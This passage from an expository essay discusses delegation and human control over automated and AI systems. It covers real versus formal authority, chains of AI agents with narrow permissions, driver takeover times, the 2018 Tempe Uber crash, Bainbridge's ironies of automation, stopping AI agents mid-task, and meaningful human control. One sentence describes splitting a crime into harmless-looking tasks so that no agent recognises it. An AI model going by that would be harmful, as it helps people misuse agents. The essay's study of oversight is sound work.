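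Di Nucci and Santoni de Sio also ask whether a delegator needs an off switch. They think the staff can do without one, since the staff can vote to change the lights at the next meeting. But a political leader who approves the use of autonomous drones and cannot shut them down no longer controls them, although she may still be responsible for what they do. The difference seems to be speed. A month of wasted electricity does little harm, whereas a drone can kill someone long before the next meeting. To keep control of a result, a delegator must be able to take the task back before the harm she wants to avoid happens.

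### Formal and real authority

Marta may overrule Tom on anything, but she often knows too little to do so sensibly. In 1997, the economists Philippe Aghion and Jean Tirole distinguished formal authority, the right to make a decision, from real authority, effective control over it. In their model, a principal, such as an employer, has formal authority, and an agent works for her. She makes the decision herself if she knows enough about it. If she doesn't but the agent does, she follows his recommendation, as long as their interests are close enough that this is better than doing nothing or choosing blindly.

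Suppose that Marta knows enough to make 20% of the bakery's decisions and Tom knows enough to make 90%, and that what one knows is independent of what the other knows. She makes 20% of the decisions herself. Of the other 80%, Tom knows enough to decide nine-tenths, so he in effect decides

0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72

or 72% of the total, although she could overrule him every time. In the remaining 8%, neither of them knows what to do. An outsider could not discover this by counting how often Marta overrules Tom. An employer who never overrules anyone may agree with every recommendation or may not understand any of them.

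Marta need not worry that Tom decides 72% of cases if he wants what she wants. Let *c* be the share of his decisions that she would have made the same way had she known what he knows. The bakery then does what she would have chosen in 0.2 + 0.72*c* of all cases, which is 56% if *c* is 0.5 and about 85% if *c* is 0.9. If she refused to follow advice she could not assess, the figure would be only 20%. She can therefore have more control over how the bakery does by letting Tom decide most things, provided he agrees with her because she chose and instructed him well rather than by luck.

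Marta could also learn more about the business, but Aghion and Tirole pointed out that an agent who expects to be overruled has less reason to find things out. If Marta studied until she could make 50% of the decisions and Tom's figure fell to 40% as a result, she would get what she wanted in 0.5 + 0.2*c* of cases. This is an improvement only if *c* is below about 0.58. Close supervision is therefore most useful when the agent's aims are very different from the principal's. Overruling software does not discourage it, so this effect may be smaller when the agent is a machine. A principal with many agents, by contrast, knows less about each agent's work, so more of the real authority passes to them, as it does to Rosa's 40 morphine pumps.

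### The power to decide what to delegate

In 2019, the philosophers Luciano Floridi and Josh Cowls proposed five principles for the use of AI in society. Under their principle of autonomy, people should keep the power to decide which decisions to delegate. They may give up a decision when there is a strong enough reason, such as a better result, but they should in principle be able to take it back. The principle does not require people to keep any particular decision, so Marta could delegate almost everything as long as she chose to do so herself.

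This power can also be merely formal. Marta chooses which decisions to leave to Tom, but if Tom is her only source of information about how well he makes them, he has most of the real authority over that choice too. She needs some information that does not come from him, such as complaints from customers or a visit from her sister.

Keeping control also requires being able to reverse several delegations together, not just each one separately. Marta might delegate the ordering, the baking and the accounts, knowing that she could take back any one of them tomorrow by working four hours a day. If Tom left without notice, she would have to take back all three and work twelve hours a day. Someone who applied Floridi and Cowls's principle to each decision in turn would approve all three delegations and might never ask whether Marta could reverse them together.

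The principle also has to specify whose power it protects. When a hospital lets pumps set morphine doses, its managers decide what to delegate and can change their minds. The patient may have had no say, like the university staff whose administrators installed the lights.

### Chains of delegation

An agent that accepts a task may pass part of it on to someone else, who may do the same. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026), a paper from the AI company Google DeepMind, proposes rules for such chains, whether they consist of AI agents, people or both. It defines intelligent delegation as a series of decisions about who does what, which also transfers authority and responsibility, makes roles and limits clear, and establishes trust. Under these rules the transfer is only partial, because an agent that passes on a task should still be able to replace whoever is doing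 it and remains answerable for the result.

They set five requirements:

- dynamic assessment: the delegator keeps checking whether the other agent has the ability, time and resources for the task, and does not rely only on its reputation
- adaptive execution: the delegator can change the plan or switch to another agent partway through
- structural transparency: records show who did what, so that people can tell incompetence from malice
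- scalable market coordination: very large numbers of agents can advertise tasks and bid for them
- systemic resilience: agents have strict roles and limits, and there is enough variety among them that one fault does not bring them all down

Assessment and transparency help a delegator check the work, adaptive execution lets her take the task back, and strict roles limit the means the delegate can use. The market requirement has more to do with efficiency than with control. The paper proposes this scheme but reports no trial of it.

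Suppose Nadia asks her AI assistant to arrange a trip to a conference with a budget of €2,000. The assistant delegates the hotel booking to a booking agent, which delegates the payment to a payment agent. Tomašev and colleagues want each agent to pass on only the permissions that the smaller task requires. The booking agent might get Nadia's dates and €600 but no access to her email, and the payment agent might get permission to pay one invoice. If a fraudster tricks the payment agent, Nadia can lose the price of a hotel room but not the whole budget.

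An agent can be good at booking hotels and bad at judging other agents, so Tomašev and colleagues suggest that some agents may also need separate rules about which permissions they can grant, or an outside verifier to approve those permissions. In high-stakes work such as healthcare, a permission would last only as long as the task. If an agent's reputation suddenly fell or it began to behave suspiciously, the system would cancel its permissions along the whole chain.

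Each agent in the chain passes on narrower authority than it has, but remains responsible for its subcontractor's mistakes. If the payment agent pays the wrong hotel, the assistant holds the booking agent liable, and the booking agent seeks compensation from the payment agent. The assistant usually cannot watch the payment agent directly, and Nadia is one step further removed. The assistant gets a signed report from the booking agent, so it is monitoring how well the booking agent monitors others.

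Narrow permissions limit the damage from a mistake, but the purpose of an instruction can still be lost as agents pass it on. Nadia has a bad knee and wants a hotel within walking distance of the conference. Her assistant asks for one within a kilometre, and the booking agent finds one 900 metres away, at the top of a steep hill. Every agent has stayed within its limits and done what it was told. Tomašev and colleagues borrow the term "zone of indifference" from the study of organisations to describe the range of instructions that an agent carries out without thinking about them. If the zone is wide, small misunderstandings pass quickly down a long chain. The researchers want agents to stop and ask when an instruction is permissible but unclear.

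A simple calculation shows how quickly errors can build up. If a chain has five links, each link carries out its instructions faithfully 95% of the time, and their failures are independent, then the whole chain succeeds with probability

0.95⁵ ≈ 0.77

or 77%. Now suppose someone checks the work at each link and corrects 80% of the failures. Each link then succeeds 0.95 + 0.05 × 0.8 = 99% of the time, and the chain succeeds with probability

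0.99⁵ ≈ 0.95

Without checks, a chain of 14 links is more likely to fail than to succeed. With them, it takes 69 links.

One check at the end would do just as well if it also corrected 80% of failures, since it would raise the success rate from 77% to about 95%. But mistakes are harder to correct at the end, because the checker has to recognise errors from any link and somebody may already have paid for the hotel. Tomašev and colleagues therefore propose dividing a task until somebody can verify the result of each piece. This works less well when the pieces are easier to verify than the aim. A checker could confirm that the hotel is within a kilometre, within budget and available on the right nights, and Nadia would still be unable to walk to the conference.

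A checker that is a copy of the agent that did the work may overlook the same things. If each link's checker misses half of the link's errors for this reason and corrects 80% of the rest, it corrects only 40% overall, and the chain succeeds 86% of the time instead of 95%. Coinciding failures are not always bad, though. If all five links failed on exactly the same tasks, the chain would succeed 95% of the time even without checks.

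No one can reasonably expect Nadia to audit the fifth agent in a chain. Tomašev and colleagues propose "liability firebreaks", points at which an agent must either accept full liability for everything that happens further down the chain or stop and ask the person at the top to renew its authority. Only stopping to ask returns control to Nadia. If an agent accepts liability, she may get her money back, but her hotel will still be at the top of a hill. To avoid a flood of requests like the one from Rosa's 40 pumps, Tomašev and colleagues would reserve interruptions for important or uncertain decisions.

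Delegators can also overuse the power to take a task back. Tomašev and colleagues warn that a task may pass back and forth between barely qualified agents if delegators switch agents at the first sign of trouble. They suggest waiting periods and higher fees for frequent switching.

Limits on agents can protect the person who delegates to them, but they do less to protect other people from that person. Someone planning a crime can split it into tasks that each look harmless, so that no agent recognizes the crime. Giving each agent only the information it needs makes this easier. Nadia has a good reason to keep the payment agent from reading her email, but a fraudster could use the same restriction to hide a fraud from the agent.

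### When to give up direct control

A delegator should consider both who is better at the task and whose mistakes she can catch in time to fix. If Marta decorates 100 wedding cakes, she spoils four but notices in time to rescue three. Tom spoils only two in 100, but Marta doesn't hear about them until after the weddings. Although Tom is the better decorator, she loses two cakes by delegating to him instead of one by doing the work herself. If she could see a photograph of each cake before it left the shop, she might rescue both of the cakes he spoiled and have good reason to let him decorate them all.

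Tomašev and colleagues want tighter limits on tasks that nobody can undo, such as deleting a database or making a financial trade, than on tasks such as drafting an email. They also note that negotiating, monitoring and verifying take time and resources, so some tasks are too small to be worth delegating with all these safeguards. For example, Marta could make her own tea in less time than it would take her to explain how she likes it.

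Di Nucci and Santoni de Sio identify two risks that favour direct, conscious control. The routine that guides an automatic action may conflict with the agent's wider goals, or someone else may take over the action and turn it against her. They illustrate the first risk, which can arise without any machine, with Kenneth Parks, a Canadian who in 1987 drove to his parents-in-law's house and attacked them, killing his mother-in-law, apparently while sleepwalking. A jury acquitted him. Driving is a skill that people perform largely without attention, and this normally serves them well. Whether someone should let a routine run, in her own body or in a machine, depends on how likely it is to start at the wrong time and whether she could stop it.

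One of Yampolskiy's cases is an obedient car that stops on a motorway when its passenger tells it to. Nyholm reports Yampolskiy's conclusion that full control and complete safety may be impossible to combine, at least in some circumstances. As a compromise, the passenger could keep control over whether the car stops and delegate finding a safe place to the car. But if she has seen a child whom the car's sensors have missed, she needs it to brake at once. Which design is better depends on how often passengers see dangers that the car misses, compared with how often they give foolish orders.

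### Whether control is good in itself

Nyholm thinks we value some control for itself, while the case for delegation has so far assumed that people want it for its results. His main example is self-control. The Stoics regarded it as part of virtue, and Kant thought it was part of a person's inner worth, though good only when combined with a good will. Nyholm also mentions the gymnast Simone Biles, whom people admire for her control over her body. A gymnast who delegated the difficult parts to a motorised suit might land more reliably, but nobody would admire her control.

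Control over another adult usually seems bad in itself, with slavery as the extreme case. Nyholm adds that people can want too much of even a good kind of control, which is why we call some people control freaks.

Nyholm applies these judgements to AI. A person's control over an AI system, like a hospital's, can sometimes count as self-control, because a system that pursues her goals may be an extension of her agency. Such control could then be good in itself as well as useful. Losing control of the system would be a little like getting drunk and losing control of a car. But if a robot were a person, or represented one, complete control over it would be wrong or would at least symbolise something wrong. Nyholm's "new control problem" is the question of when it is unambiguously good to keep complete control over robots and AI.

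Nyholm sees a dilemma in humanlike robots, because losing control of them may be unsafe and keeping it may be morally troubling. When Elon Musk presented plans for a humanoid robot in 2021, he promised that people would be able to overpower it or run away from it. That robot was to have no face, and Nyholm thinks the same promise would be more disturbing if the robot looked and behaved like a real woman. He doubts that robots will ever be persons, so his objection is mainly to what such control would represent. He recommends not making robots humanlike without a strong reason, and mentions Kaspar, a robot used in experimental therapy for autistic children, as a case where there may be one.

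One reply to Nyholm is that nobody wants complete control. If people decided everything an AI system did, and when and how it did it, they would lose most of the benefit of having it. Even a jealous husband who tries to control what his wife wears and whom she meets does not want to decide how often she blinks. People want considerable control, meaning control that is extensive and robust enough for the situation. On this view, considerable control over other people is often acceptable, and may even be a duty. Parents, teachers and employers have it, within the limits of their roles. For example, a teacher may stop a pupil from smoking in class but may not make him befriend a classmate he dislikes.

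The first point is right but does not resolve the dilemma, because considerable control over another adult can still be bad. The second is a stronger objection to Nyholm because it shows that controlling persons is not wrong in itself. Delegation helps explain why some control over persons is acceptable. Marta has all four powers over the task she gave Tom, but none over his friendships or religion, and he agreed to the job and can resign. Parents have wider powers because small children cannot yet look after themselves. Nyholm could answer that a humanlike robot built to serve has not agreed to its work and has no prospect of outgrowing it, so it represents a servant without rights better than an employee.

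If the robot is not a person, however, the arrangement does not wrong it. Nyholm's objection then depends on what people see in such a robot, and perhaps on whether controlling one makes them more inclined to control each other. That is partly an empirical question, and his argument includes no evidence about it. There is better evidence of harm when software controls people. Tomašev and colleagues note that ride-hailing and logistics firms already delegate managers' work to software that assigns tasks to workers, sets their targets and enforces rules of behaviour. They cite a growing literature that links these systems to worse jobs, stress and health risks.

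## Handing control over and taking it back

If Marta sells the bakery to Tom, she can no longer limit what he spends or ask her sister to replace him. She has transferred control of the bakery, where before she had only delegated running it. In a transfer, one agent gains control that another loses. A transfer can look just like delegation from outside until the two people disagree, because a bakery whose owner never interferes runs much as it would if she had sold it.

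A handover happens at an identifiable time, such as when an owner signs a sale or a driver takes the wheel from an automated car. Control can also pass gradually. Suppose Marta keeps the bakery but stops reading the accounts, loses touch with the suppliers and never finds anyone to replace her sister, who has moved abroad. Control may pass to Tom over several years without anybody deciding that it should.

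### Handover, seizure, abandonment and lapse

A captain can stop controlling her ship in several ways. She can hand it over to another captain, or pirates can seize it. She and her crew can abandon it. Or she can fall asleep alone on the bridge, in which case her control lapses. Only the handover and the seizure are transfers of control, because abandonment and lapse leave nobody controlling the ship.

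The captain's consent doesn't affect how much control the newcomers have, since pirates who can sail the ship control it as fully as a relief captain would. But it does affect how well they start, because the captain tells her relief about the faulty pump before the handover, while pirates have to discover it themselves.

Control can be abandoned or lapse without anyone else gaining it. People easily overlook this because they think of control as something like money moving between accounts. Calvert (2025), in *Principles and Framework for the Operationalisation of Meaningful Human Control*, warns that drivers give up part of their control to automated cars, and that this has led to lethally dangerous situations with no clear human control. Whether the car gains what the driver gives up depends on how control is defined. For Chin and colleagues, software that drives to an address someone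 else chose has no control of its own, so the driver's control may disappear. Handovers are easier to describe if we follow Wiener and count whatever is steering and braking as a controller, including software.

### The steps of a handover

Suppose Lena is reading in an automated car on a motorway when the car approaches roadworks that its software cannot handle. She has to take over. This requires six steps, and any of them can fail.

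| Step | What should happen | What a failure leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Request | The car asks Lena to take over while there is still time | No controller once the car reaches the roadworks |
| Notice | She hears, sees or feels the request | No controller, for the same reason |
| Grasp | She works out where the lanes, cones and other cars are | No effective controller: she steers without knowing where to go |
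| Acceptance | She shows that she is taking over | None, if the car mistakes a nudge of the wheel for acceptance; two, if it fails to register that she is steering |
| Ability | Her hands are free, she can reach the pedals, and she can handle the car | No effective controller |
| Release | The car stops steering and braking | Two, if it holds on after she starts; none, if it lets go before she is ready |

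Most of these failures are much less serious if the car can stop safely by itself, because it can then wait for Lena at the side of the road. Otherwise, a lot depends on when the car releases control. Let *a* be the time at which Lena becomes able to control the car and *r* the time at which the car releases control. If *r* comes first, nobody controls the car for *a* − *r* seconds, and at 120 km/h it travels 33 metres per second. If *a* comes first, Lena and the car can both control it for *r* − *a* seconds.

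Designers can rarely make one party take control at the exact moment the other gives it up, so they have to choose whether to risk an overlap or a gap. Two people passing a baby both hold on for a moment, because an overlap does no harm and a gap could be fatal. On a single-track railway, a gap is safer. A driver may enter the track only with a token, and gives it up before the next driver gets it, so that two drivers never have the right to use the track at once. With a steering wheel, an overlap is generally safer than a gap, although two controllers who steer in opposite directions can cancel each other out.

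Pilots who share a cockpit say "I have control" and "You have control" so that each knows the other has understood. This exchange establishes who has the right to fly the aircraft, but not whether the pilot who has just accepted control can see the runway.

A person can be given the right to steer before she is able to use it. Suppose the car sounds a chime, tells Lena that she is in charge, and stops driving. She takes three seconds to put down her book and understand what is happening. Lena had nominal control from the chime onward, but no one had effective control during those three seconds, so this was a lapse followed by a recovery rather than a direct transfer.

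Even if control is an ability, and Lena was able to drive all along, she did not have control over every outcome before she looked up. Frankfurt's coasting driver has control while doing nothing because he can intervene in time. Whether Lena can do so depends on the outcome. From the moment of the chime, she has control over where the car will be in five minutes, but not over whether it hits a cone 100 metres ahead, because at 120 km/h it gets there in three seconds. Control over different outcomes therefore passes to her at different moments, and a manufacturer that names a single moment for the handover has picked one of them.

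### How long drivers take

Zhang, de Winter and colleagues (2019), in *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving*, pooled 129 studies with 4,556 participants. They defined take-over time as the time from a request to take control, or from a critical event on the road, until the driver braked, steered or pressed a button. The studies reported 520 average times for different groups and conditions, ranging from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds, with a mean of 2.72 and a standard deviation of 1.45. At 120 km/h, a car covers 91 metres in 2.72 seconds and 660 metres in 19.79.

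The spread is so wide partly because drivers take longer to take over when they have more time. In experiments that compared a short time limit with a long one, drivers took an average of 1.35 seconds longer under the long one. The slowest group had a countdown of 60 seconds, which gave them no reason to hurry. Zhang and colleagues distinguish the ability to take over quickly from the motivation to do so, and note that drivers with time to spare check their mirrors and adjust their position first. An average of 20 seconds therefore doesn't show that any driver needed that long.

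Takeover time also depends on what the driver was doing. Holding a phone or another device added 1.33 seconds, or 44 metres at 120 km/h, whereas a visual task that left the hands free added only 0.29 seconds. (*Non-driving-related tasks and drivers’ takeover time*, a meta-analysis of 42 papers, divides such tasks into visual, auditory, motoric and mental.) Drivers were one second faster the second time they had to take over. A few studies found that drivers took over 1.41 seconds sooner when the request used sound or vibration than when it was purely visual, which a driver who is reading may not see. Zhang and colleagues found no consistent effect of age, perhaps because older drivers compensate for slower reactions by being more cautious.

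These figures probably make handovers look easier than they are. Only five of the studies used a real car. Many participants took over repeatedly and got better at it, and the averages leave out people who never reacted. Drivers with little time may also react quickly but sometimes brake or swerve dangerously. Most importantly, crashes come from the slowest drivers rather than the average ones. If 999 drivers in 1,000 take over within ten seconds, a country with a million handovers a day will still have 1,000 late ones.

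Two earlier reviews that Zhang and colleagues discuss suggested that a fully distracted driver needs at least seven seconds to take back control, and that ten seems adequate. Zhang and colleagues refuse to recommend any figure based on averages. They would rather give drivers more time, through longer-range sensors or cars that warn each other.

A car cannot warn its driver of an obstacle before detecting it. In 2018, Uber was testing a modified Volvo with long-range radar that reached up to 180 metres, according to the US National Transportation Safety Board's accident report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). At 120 km/h, a car would reach a stationary obstacle 5.4 seconds after detecting it at that range, so it could not give ten seconds' warning. Uber limited its tests in the area to 45 mph (72 km/h), which allowed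 up to nine seconds.

### The Tempe crash

At 9:58 p.m. on 18 March 2018, a Volvo driven by Uber's software killed a 49-year-old woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, away from any crossing. The operator in the driver's seat, whose phone was streaming a television show, had instructions to watch the road, hold her hands above the wheel and her foot above the brake, and take over in an emergency.

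| Seconds before impact | Software | Operator |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | | Looks down towards the phone |
| 5.6 | Detects the pedestrian by radar and classifies her as a vehicle | Looking down |
| 5.2 to 2.7 | Switches between "vehicle" and "other"; predicts that she will stay still or travel along the next lane | Looking down |
| 2.6 | Classifies her as a bicycle, at first a stationary one | Looking down |
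| 1.5 | Classifies her as "other", partly in the car's lane; plans to steer round her | Looking down |
| 1.2 | Classifies her as a bicycle directly in its path; can no longer steer round her; suppresses braking for one second, without an alert | Looking down |
| 1 | Still suppressing braking | Looks up |
| 0.2 | Sounds an alert and begins a gradual slowdown | |
| 0.02 | | Turns the wheel, which disengages the software |
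| 0 | Hits the pedestrian at 39 mph (63 km/h) | |

The operator braked 0.7 seconds after the impact. The software had tracked the pedestrian for more than five seconds without predicting that she would cross. Each time it reclassified her, it discarded the record of where she had been, so it could not use her past movement to predict her path. Its designers had also not accounted for people crossing away from a crosswalk.

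The developers had made the software suppress braking for one second because they worried that false alarms might make the car brake violently for no reason. During that second, the software was supposed to check the hazard and look for another path, or the operator was supposed to take over. If the software still could not avoid a collision within its braking limits, it would not brake hard just to reduce the impact.

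When the suppression began, the car was doing 43 mph and had about 22 metres to go. Police calculated that it could slow at an average of 0.92 g on that road, which would have stopped it in about 21 metres. Brakes take a moment to build up force, so the car might still have hit her, but much more slowly. The software limited braking to 0.71 g, so the car would have needed about 27 metres to stop even if it had braked that hard immediately.

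The software did not request a handover until 0.2 seconds before the impact, when the car was less than four metres from the pedestrian. Nineteen minutes earlier, the car had alerted the same operator that the software was disengaging, and she had taken manual control three seconds later. An alert at the start of the suppression would have given her only 1.2 seconds. A request at that stage was unlikely to work for someone looking at a phone, so the design depended on her already watching.

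The crash was therefore arguably not a failed handover. The operator never formally gave up control, because she was supposed to be ready to intervene throughout, like Frankfurt's driver on the hill. The NTSB found that she had a clear view of the pedestrian 5.6 seconds before the impact and, if attentive, would likely have had time to avoid the crash or reduce its force. Whenever she looked down, she lost effective control and nobody else gained it. She was looking down for 34% of the time the car was moving on public roads, once for 26.5 seconds.

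The Volvo's factory-installed emergency braking switched off whenever Uber's software was driving. This was partly because the two systems' radars might interfere with each other, and partly because the brake module had no way to assign priority if both systems sent it braking commands. Switching off Volvo's system prevented a conflict, but Uber's software would not brake hard in an emergency like this. Volvo later simulated the crash with its own system switched on, in 20 variations of the pedestrian's movements. The car missed her in 17 and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three, although the simulation assumed that the sensors worked perfectly.

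A second person in the car might also have noticed. Until autumn 2017, Uber put two people in each test car, one to watch the road and one to record events on a laptop. It then gave both jobs to one operator with a tablet, which let it run more cars. Cameras filmed the operators, but managers rarely checked the recordings.

The NTSB named the operator's failure to monitor the road and the software as the probable cause. It listed several contributing factors, including Uber's poor risk assessment, weak oversight of operators and lack of measures against complacency, the pedestrian's crossing where she did while impaired by drugs, and Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing. The NTSB does not assign legal fault, and its findings do not settle who deserves the blame. Uber afterwards removed the one-second suppression period, kept Volvo's braking active with a rule for which system took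 priority, and put a second person back in each car.

### People kept for emergencies

The Tempe operator had driven the same route in automated mode 73 times, and Uber's test cars had covered it about 50,000 times. Someone in her position has little to do and, after so many uneventful trips, little reason to expect trouble. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge had described this job 35 years earlier in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), mainly using examples from industrial plants where computers run the process and people take over when something goes wrong.

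She observed that designers often automate a task because they think people are unreliable, and then leave people the tasks they could not work out how to automate. One of these is monitoring the computer. Studies of vigilance had shown that after about half an hour, even highly motivated people cannot keep their attention on a display where very little happens. This may be less relevant to Tempe than it seems, because the operator was looking down well before half an hour had passed.

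The operator's other remaining task is taking over, which is difficult without practice. An experienced operator can move a process to a new level smoothly with a few adjustments, while a beginner overshoots and has to correct repeatedly. Physical skills decline without use, so an expert who has spent years watching a computer may have become a beginner again. If the readings swing about when she takes over, she cannot easily tell whether the plant is faulty or she has misjudged her adjustments. She is also probably taking over because something unusual has happened, which calls for more skill than normal.

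Understanding the situation takes time. Bainbridge mentions operators who came to the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. Someone who has to act at once doesn't have that time. An automatic controller can make things worse by compensating for a fault so well that nobody notices it until the controller can no longer compensate. Bainbridge therefore wanted automatic systems to fail obviously.

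Suppose the glassworks automates Ines's furnace, and the new controller needs a person to handle an emergency twice a year. With five operators sharing the shifts equally, each handles an emergency about once every two and a half years. If engineers make the controller ten times more reliable, each operator can expect one every 25 years, so whoever is on duty will probably never have handled one before. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automated systems may need the greatest investment in training.

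She suggested letting operators run the process by hand for a short time in each shift, or practise on a simulator. Neither is a complete answer, because nobody can simulate an unforeseen fault. She preferred an automatic shutdown where stopping is simple and cheap. Where a failure develops within seconds, she thought the response must be automatic. If no reliable response is possible and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, she thought nobody should build the plant.

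Her paper bases its argument on earlier studies and industrial experience, with no new experiment. The extra second that drivers needed on their first take-over fits her view that practice matters, but it is weak support because those drivers had gone without practice for minutes or hours, not years.

### When a transfer becomes irreversible

Loss of skill can make a transfer irreversible without any change in people's rights. In the first month after the glassworks automates its furnace, Ines can switch the controller off and take over within a minute. Five years later, she might need a week of practice first. Once she and her colleagues have retired, the owners would still have the legal right to return to manual control, but they would have to train new operators from scratch, perhaps with no one left to teach them. Bainbridge reports a similar concern about the automated plants of her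 day, which relied on former manual operators whose skills later generations could not be expected to have.

A transfer is irreversible, for a given purpose, when the former holder cannot regain control in time to achieve that purpose. A year of training is acceptable if the owners only want to be free of a supplier whose prices keep rising, but even a week is too long if they want to stop a furnace from overheating tonight.

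Reversing the transfer is also different from reversing its effects. The operator in Tempe regained control of the car when she turned the wheel, but that did not save the pedestrian. Conversely, Marta could sell the bakery for good and still buy another much like it.

Sometimes people make a transfer hard to reverse on purpose. In Homer's *Odyssey*, Ulysses wants to hear the Sirens, whose song lures sailors to their deaths. He plugs his crew's ears with wax and orders them to tie him to the mast, and to tie him tighter if he begs them to let him go. He gives up control over his own movements to control whether he survives the song. This resembles delegation, except that he also gives up the power to take back control until the ship has passed the island.

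Ulysses' plan to have himself tied to the mast is a good one because he knows in advance what he will want and that he will be wrong to want it. In Fischer and Ravizza's terms, he no longer responds to reasons while he listens to the Sirens, so his earlier self has the better claim to decide. Similarly, some psychiatric patients sign instructions for doctors to treat them during a future crisis even if they refuse treatment then.

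Self-binding is riskier when the later self may know something new. If Ulysses saw a rock ahead, his crew could not tell his warning from his pleading. Let *q* be the share of his later demands that are sound, *C* the cost of ignoring a sound demand and *D* the cost of obeying an unsound one. Binding himself is better than staying free if

*qC* < (1 − *q*)*D*

For Ulysses, *C* and *D* are both the loss of his life, so he should bind himself if fewer than half of his demands will be sound.

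Uber's software followed a similar rule. It waited one second before acting on any alarm, because its designers expected many alarms to be false. If failing to brake for a real hazard is 1,000 times as bad as braking hard unnecessarily, that rule makes sense only if fewer than about one alarm in 1,000 is real. Uber reported no increase in unnecessary hard braking after it dropped the rule, though by then it was testing at no more than 25 mph.

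A delay can be a compromise between staying free to take back control and giving it up completely. Someone who must wait a day before withdrawing her savings can still withdraw them, but a sudden urge will probably have passed by then. A delay works when people with a sound reason to take back control can wait until an unsound urge would have passed, but in traffic they usually cannot.

### Interrupting an AI agent

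AI agents that browse the web or edit files need a way to return control to their users. In their study of 22 agent systems, Feng and colleagues distinguish interruption, in which the user pauses or stops the agent, from takeover, in which she also starts doing the work herself. OpenAI's Operator, for example, let users take control of the environment in which the agent was working, while a research system called Cocoa let them take over individual steps of a plan. With both interruption and takeover, users don't have to rely on the agent to decide when to involve them.

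Stopping an agent is only part of taking control back, because the agent may be in the middle of a task. Feng and colleagues ask whether it should stop immediately or finish its current step, and how a user can safely undo what it has already done. They treat these as problems for designers to solve and do not measure how well the 22 systems handle them.

Suppose Nadia's assistant is moving 500 files to a new folder, and she presses stop while it is moving the 213th. If it aborts immediately, she may be left with a damaged file. If it finishes the step, the file is intact, but she has 213 files in the new folder and 287 in the old one. If it rolls everything back, all the files return to the old folder, provided no other program has used them in the meantime. Finishing the step seems best here. But if the step were a payment to a fraudster, finishing it would be the worst choice, and she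 would want the assistant to abort. If the assistant were sending emails, it could not roll back the 212 it had already sent.

No single rule suits every action, so an agent needs to assess before it starts a step whether stopping halfway would do more harm than finishing. Speed also matters, because if a user needs three seconds to notice a mistake and press stop, an agent that takes two actions a second will take about six more before it stops. The agent could pause before any action that nobody can undo, but it would then have to ask the user more often.

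After pressing stop, Nadia is in the same position as Lena looking up from her book. She has the right to continue the task but may not know which steps are complete, which are half done, and which other agents are still working on her behalf. A list of these would help her more than the stop button alone. The agent needs similar information when she hands the task back. If she has renamed the new folder and the agent resumes from its old plan, it may create a second folder under the old name and put the remaining files there.

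## Meaningful human control as tracking and tracing

Lena can take the wheel and Nadia can press stop if they notice in time that they need to. Some machines act too quickly or too far away for anyone to do that, but people may still want them under human control. Campaigners against autonomous weapons called for "meaningful human control" without a detailed theory of what it was. To provide one, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven propose two necessary conditions. Tracking requires a system to respond to the relevant human moral reasons and the relevant facts. Tracing requires at least one person who understands what the system can do and knows that others may rightly hold her responsible for what it does.

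### From one mind to a system of people and machines

They begin by rejecting two simpler proposals. One is that a person must be in the loop. Someone whose job is to press a button whenever a light comes on is in the loop, but she doesn't know enough to judge whether to press it. A person may also influence one part of a process but not a more important part. For example, she may decide when a drone takes off but have no effect on which house it hits.

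The other proposal requires a person to make a substantial difference through intentional actions. A driver who switches on an automated mode does that. But he may badly overestimate what the car can detect or be unable to react well in an emergency, so his contribution does not give him enough control either.

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven instead use Fischer and Ravizza's notion of guidance control, which a person has over an action when it comes from their own reasons-responsive mechanism. Fischer and Ravizza mainly meant a mechanism inside one person's head. Some philosophers, however, think that the mind extends into the tools a person relies on, so that someone who looks up every address in a notebook partly remembers with the notebook. If a machine can likewise be part of the mechanism through which people act, we can ask whether the whole system of people and machines responds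 to reasons, and whether it is anyone's own. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven adapt these two requirements, responsiveness to reasons and ownership, into the conditions they call tracking and tracing.

The argument needs only the claim that we can sensibly ask the same questions about a larger process that Fischer and Ravizza asked about a person's deliberation. It does not really need the stronger claim of the extended mind, since a shopkeeper can be responsible for what she does through a clerk, although nobody thinks the clerk is part of her mind. A healthy adult usually has the capacity to recognise reasons, the willingness to answer for an action and the power to stop it. But in a system of people and machines, the software may recognise the reasons, a manager may answer for the result, and a technician may have the power to stop the action. The most serious objections to the account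 come from this separation.

### What tracking requires

The term "tracking" comes from the philosopher Robert Nozick, who used it to define knowledge. On his definition, a person knows something only if she would believe it if it were true and would not believe it if it were false. Suppose someone watching a tennis final sees Federer win and concludes that he is this year's champion. Unknown to her, rain has stopped play and the channel is showing last year's final, which he won. If he goes on to win this year too, her belief is true and she had good grounds for it, but she did not know it, because she would have believed the same if he had lost.

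Applied to a car that has to notice trucks, the definition gives two requirements:

- if there were no truck ahead, the car would not register one
- if there were a truck ahead, the car would register it

Both conditions have to hold across a wide range of circumstances, so a good record is not enough. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe a program that learned to distinguish photographs of wolves from those of huskies and made no mistakes. It relied on the background, which was snowy in most of the wolf photographs, so it would have classified a husky in the snow as a wolf.

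A system under meaningful human control must track reasons as well as facts. If a commander would call off an attack because there are children in a building, the system must detect the children and call off the attack. A weapon that detected the children and fired anyway would track the facts but not the commander's reasons.

No real system does this perfectly, so somebody must decide how much responsiveness is enough. Suppose a car detects 99.9% of the trucks that cross its path, and ten cross it each year. Its owner can expect it to miss one truck in a century. A regulator responsible for 100,000 such cars can expect 1,000 misses a year, and may reasonably set a stricter standard than the owner would.

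Because the system includes its surroundings, designers can also improve tracking by changing those surroundings. A car that cannot deal safely with cyclists may track the relevant reasons well enough on a road that is closed to them. Engineers would then have improved control without changing the car, but only for as long as no cyclist strayed onto the road.

### What tracing requires

A drunk driver is responsible for a crash because we can trace it to his earlier choice to drink. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven extend this idea to cases with several people and a machine. Their example is an airliner with software that swerves to avoid other aircraft. In an emergency, a pilot may find that the software prevents him from doing what he ought to do. If he could have discovered this before take-off but didn't check, he may be responsible for a resulting collision. If he checked properly but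 a designer or inspector had made a mistake, we trace responsibility to that person. Designers therefore have a duty to give pilots a system that pilots can check.

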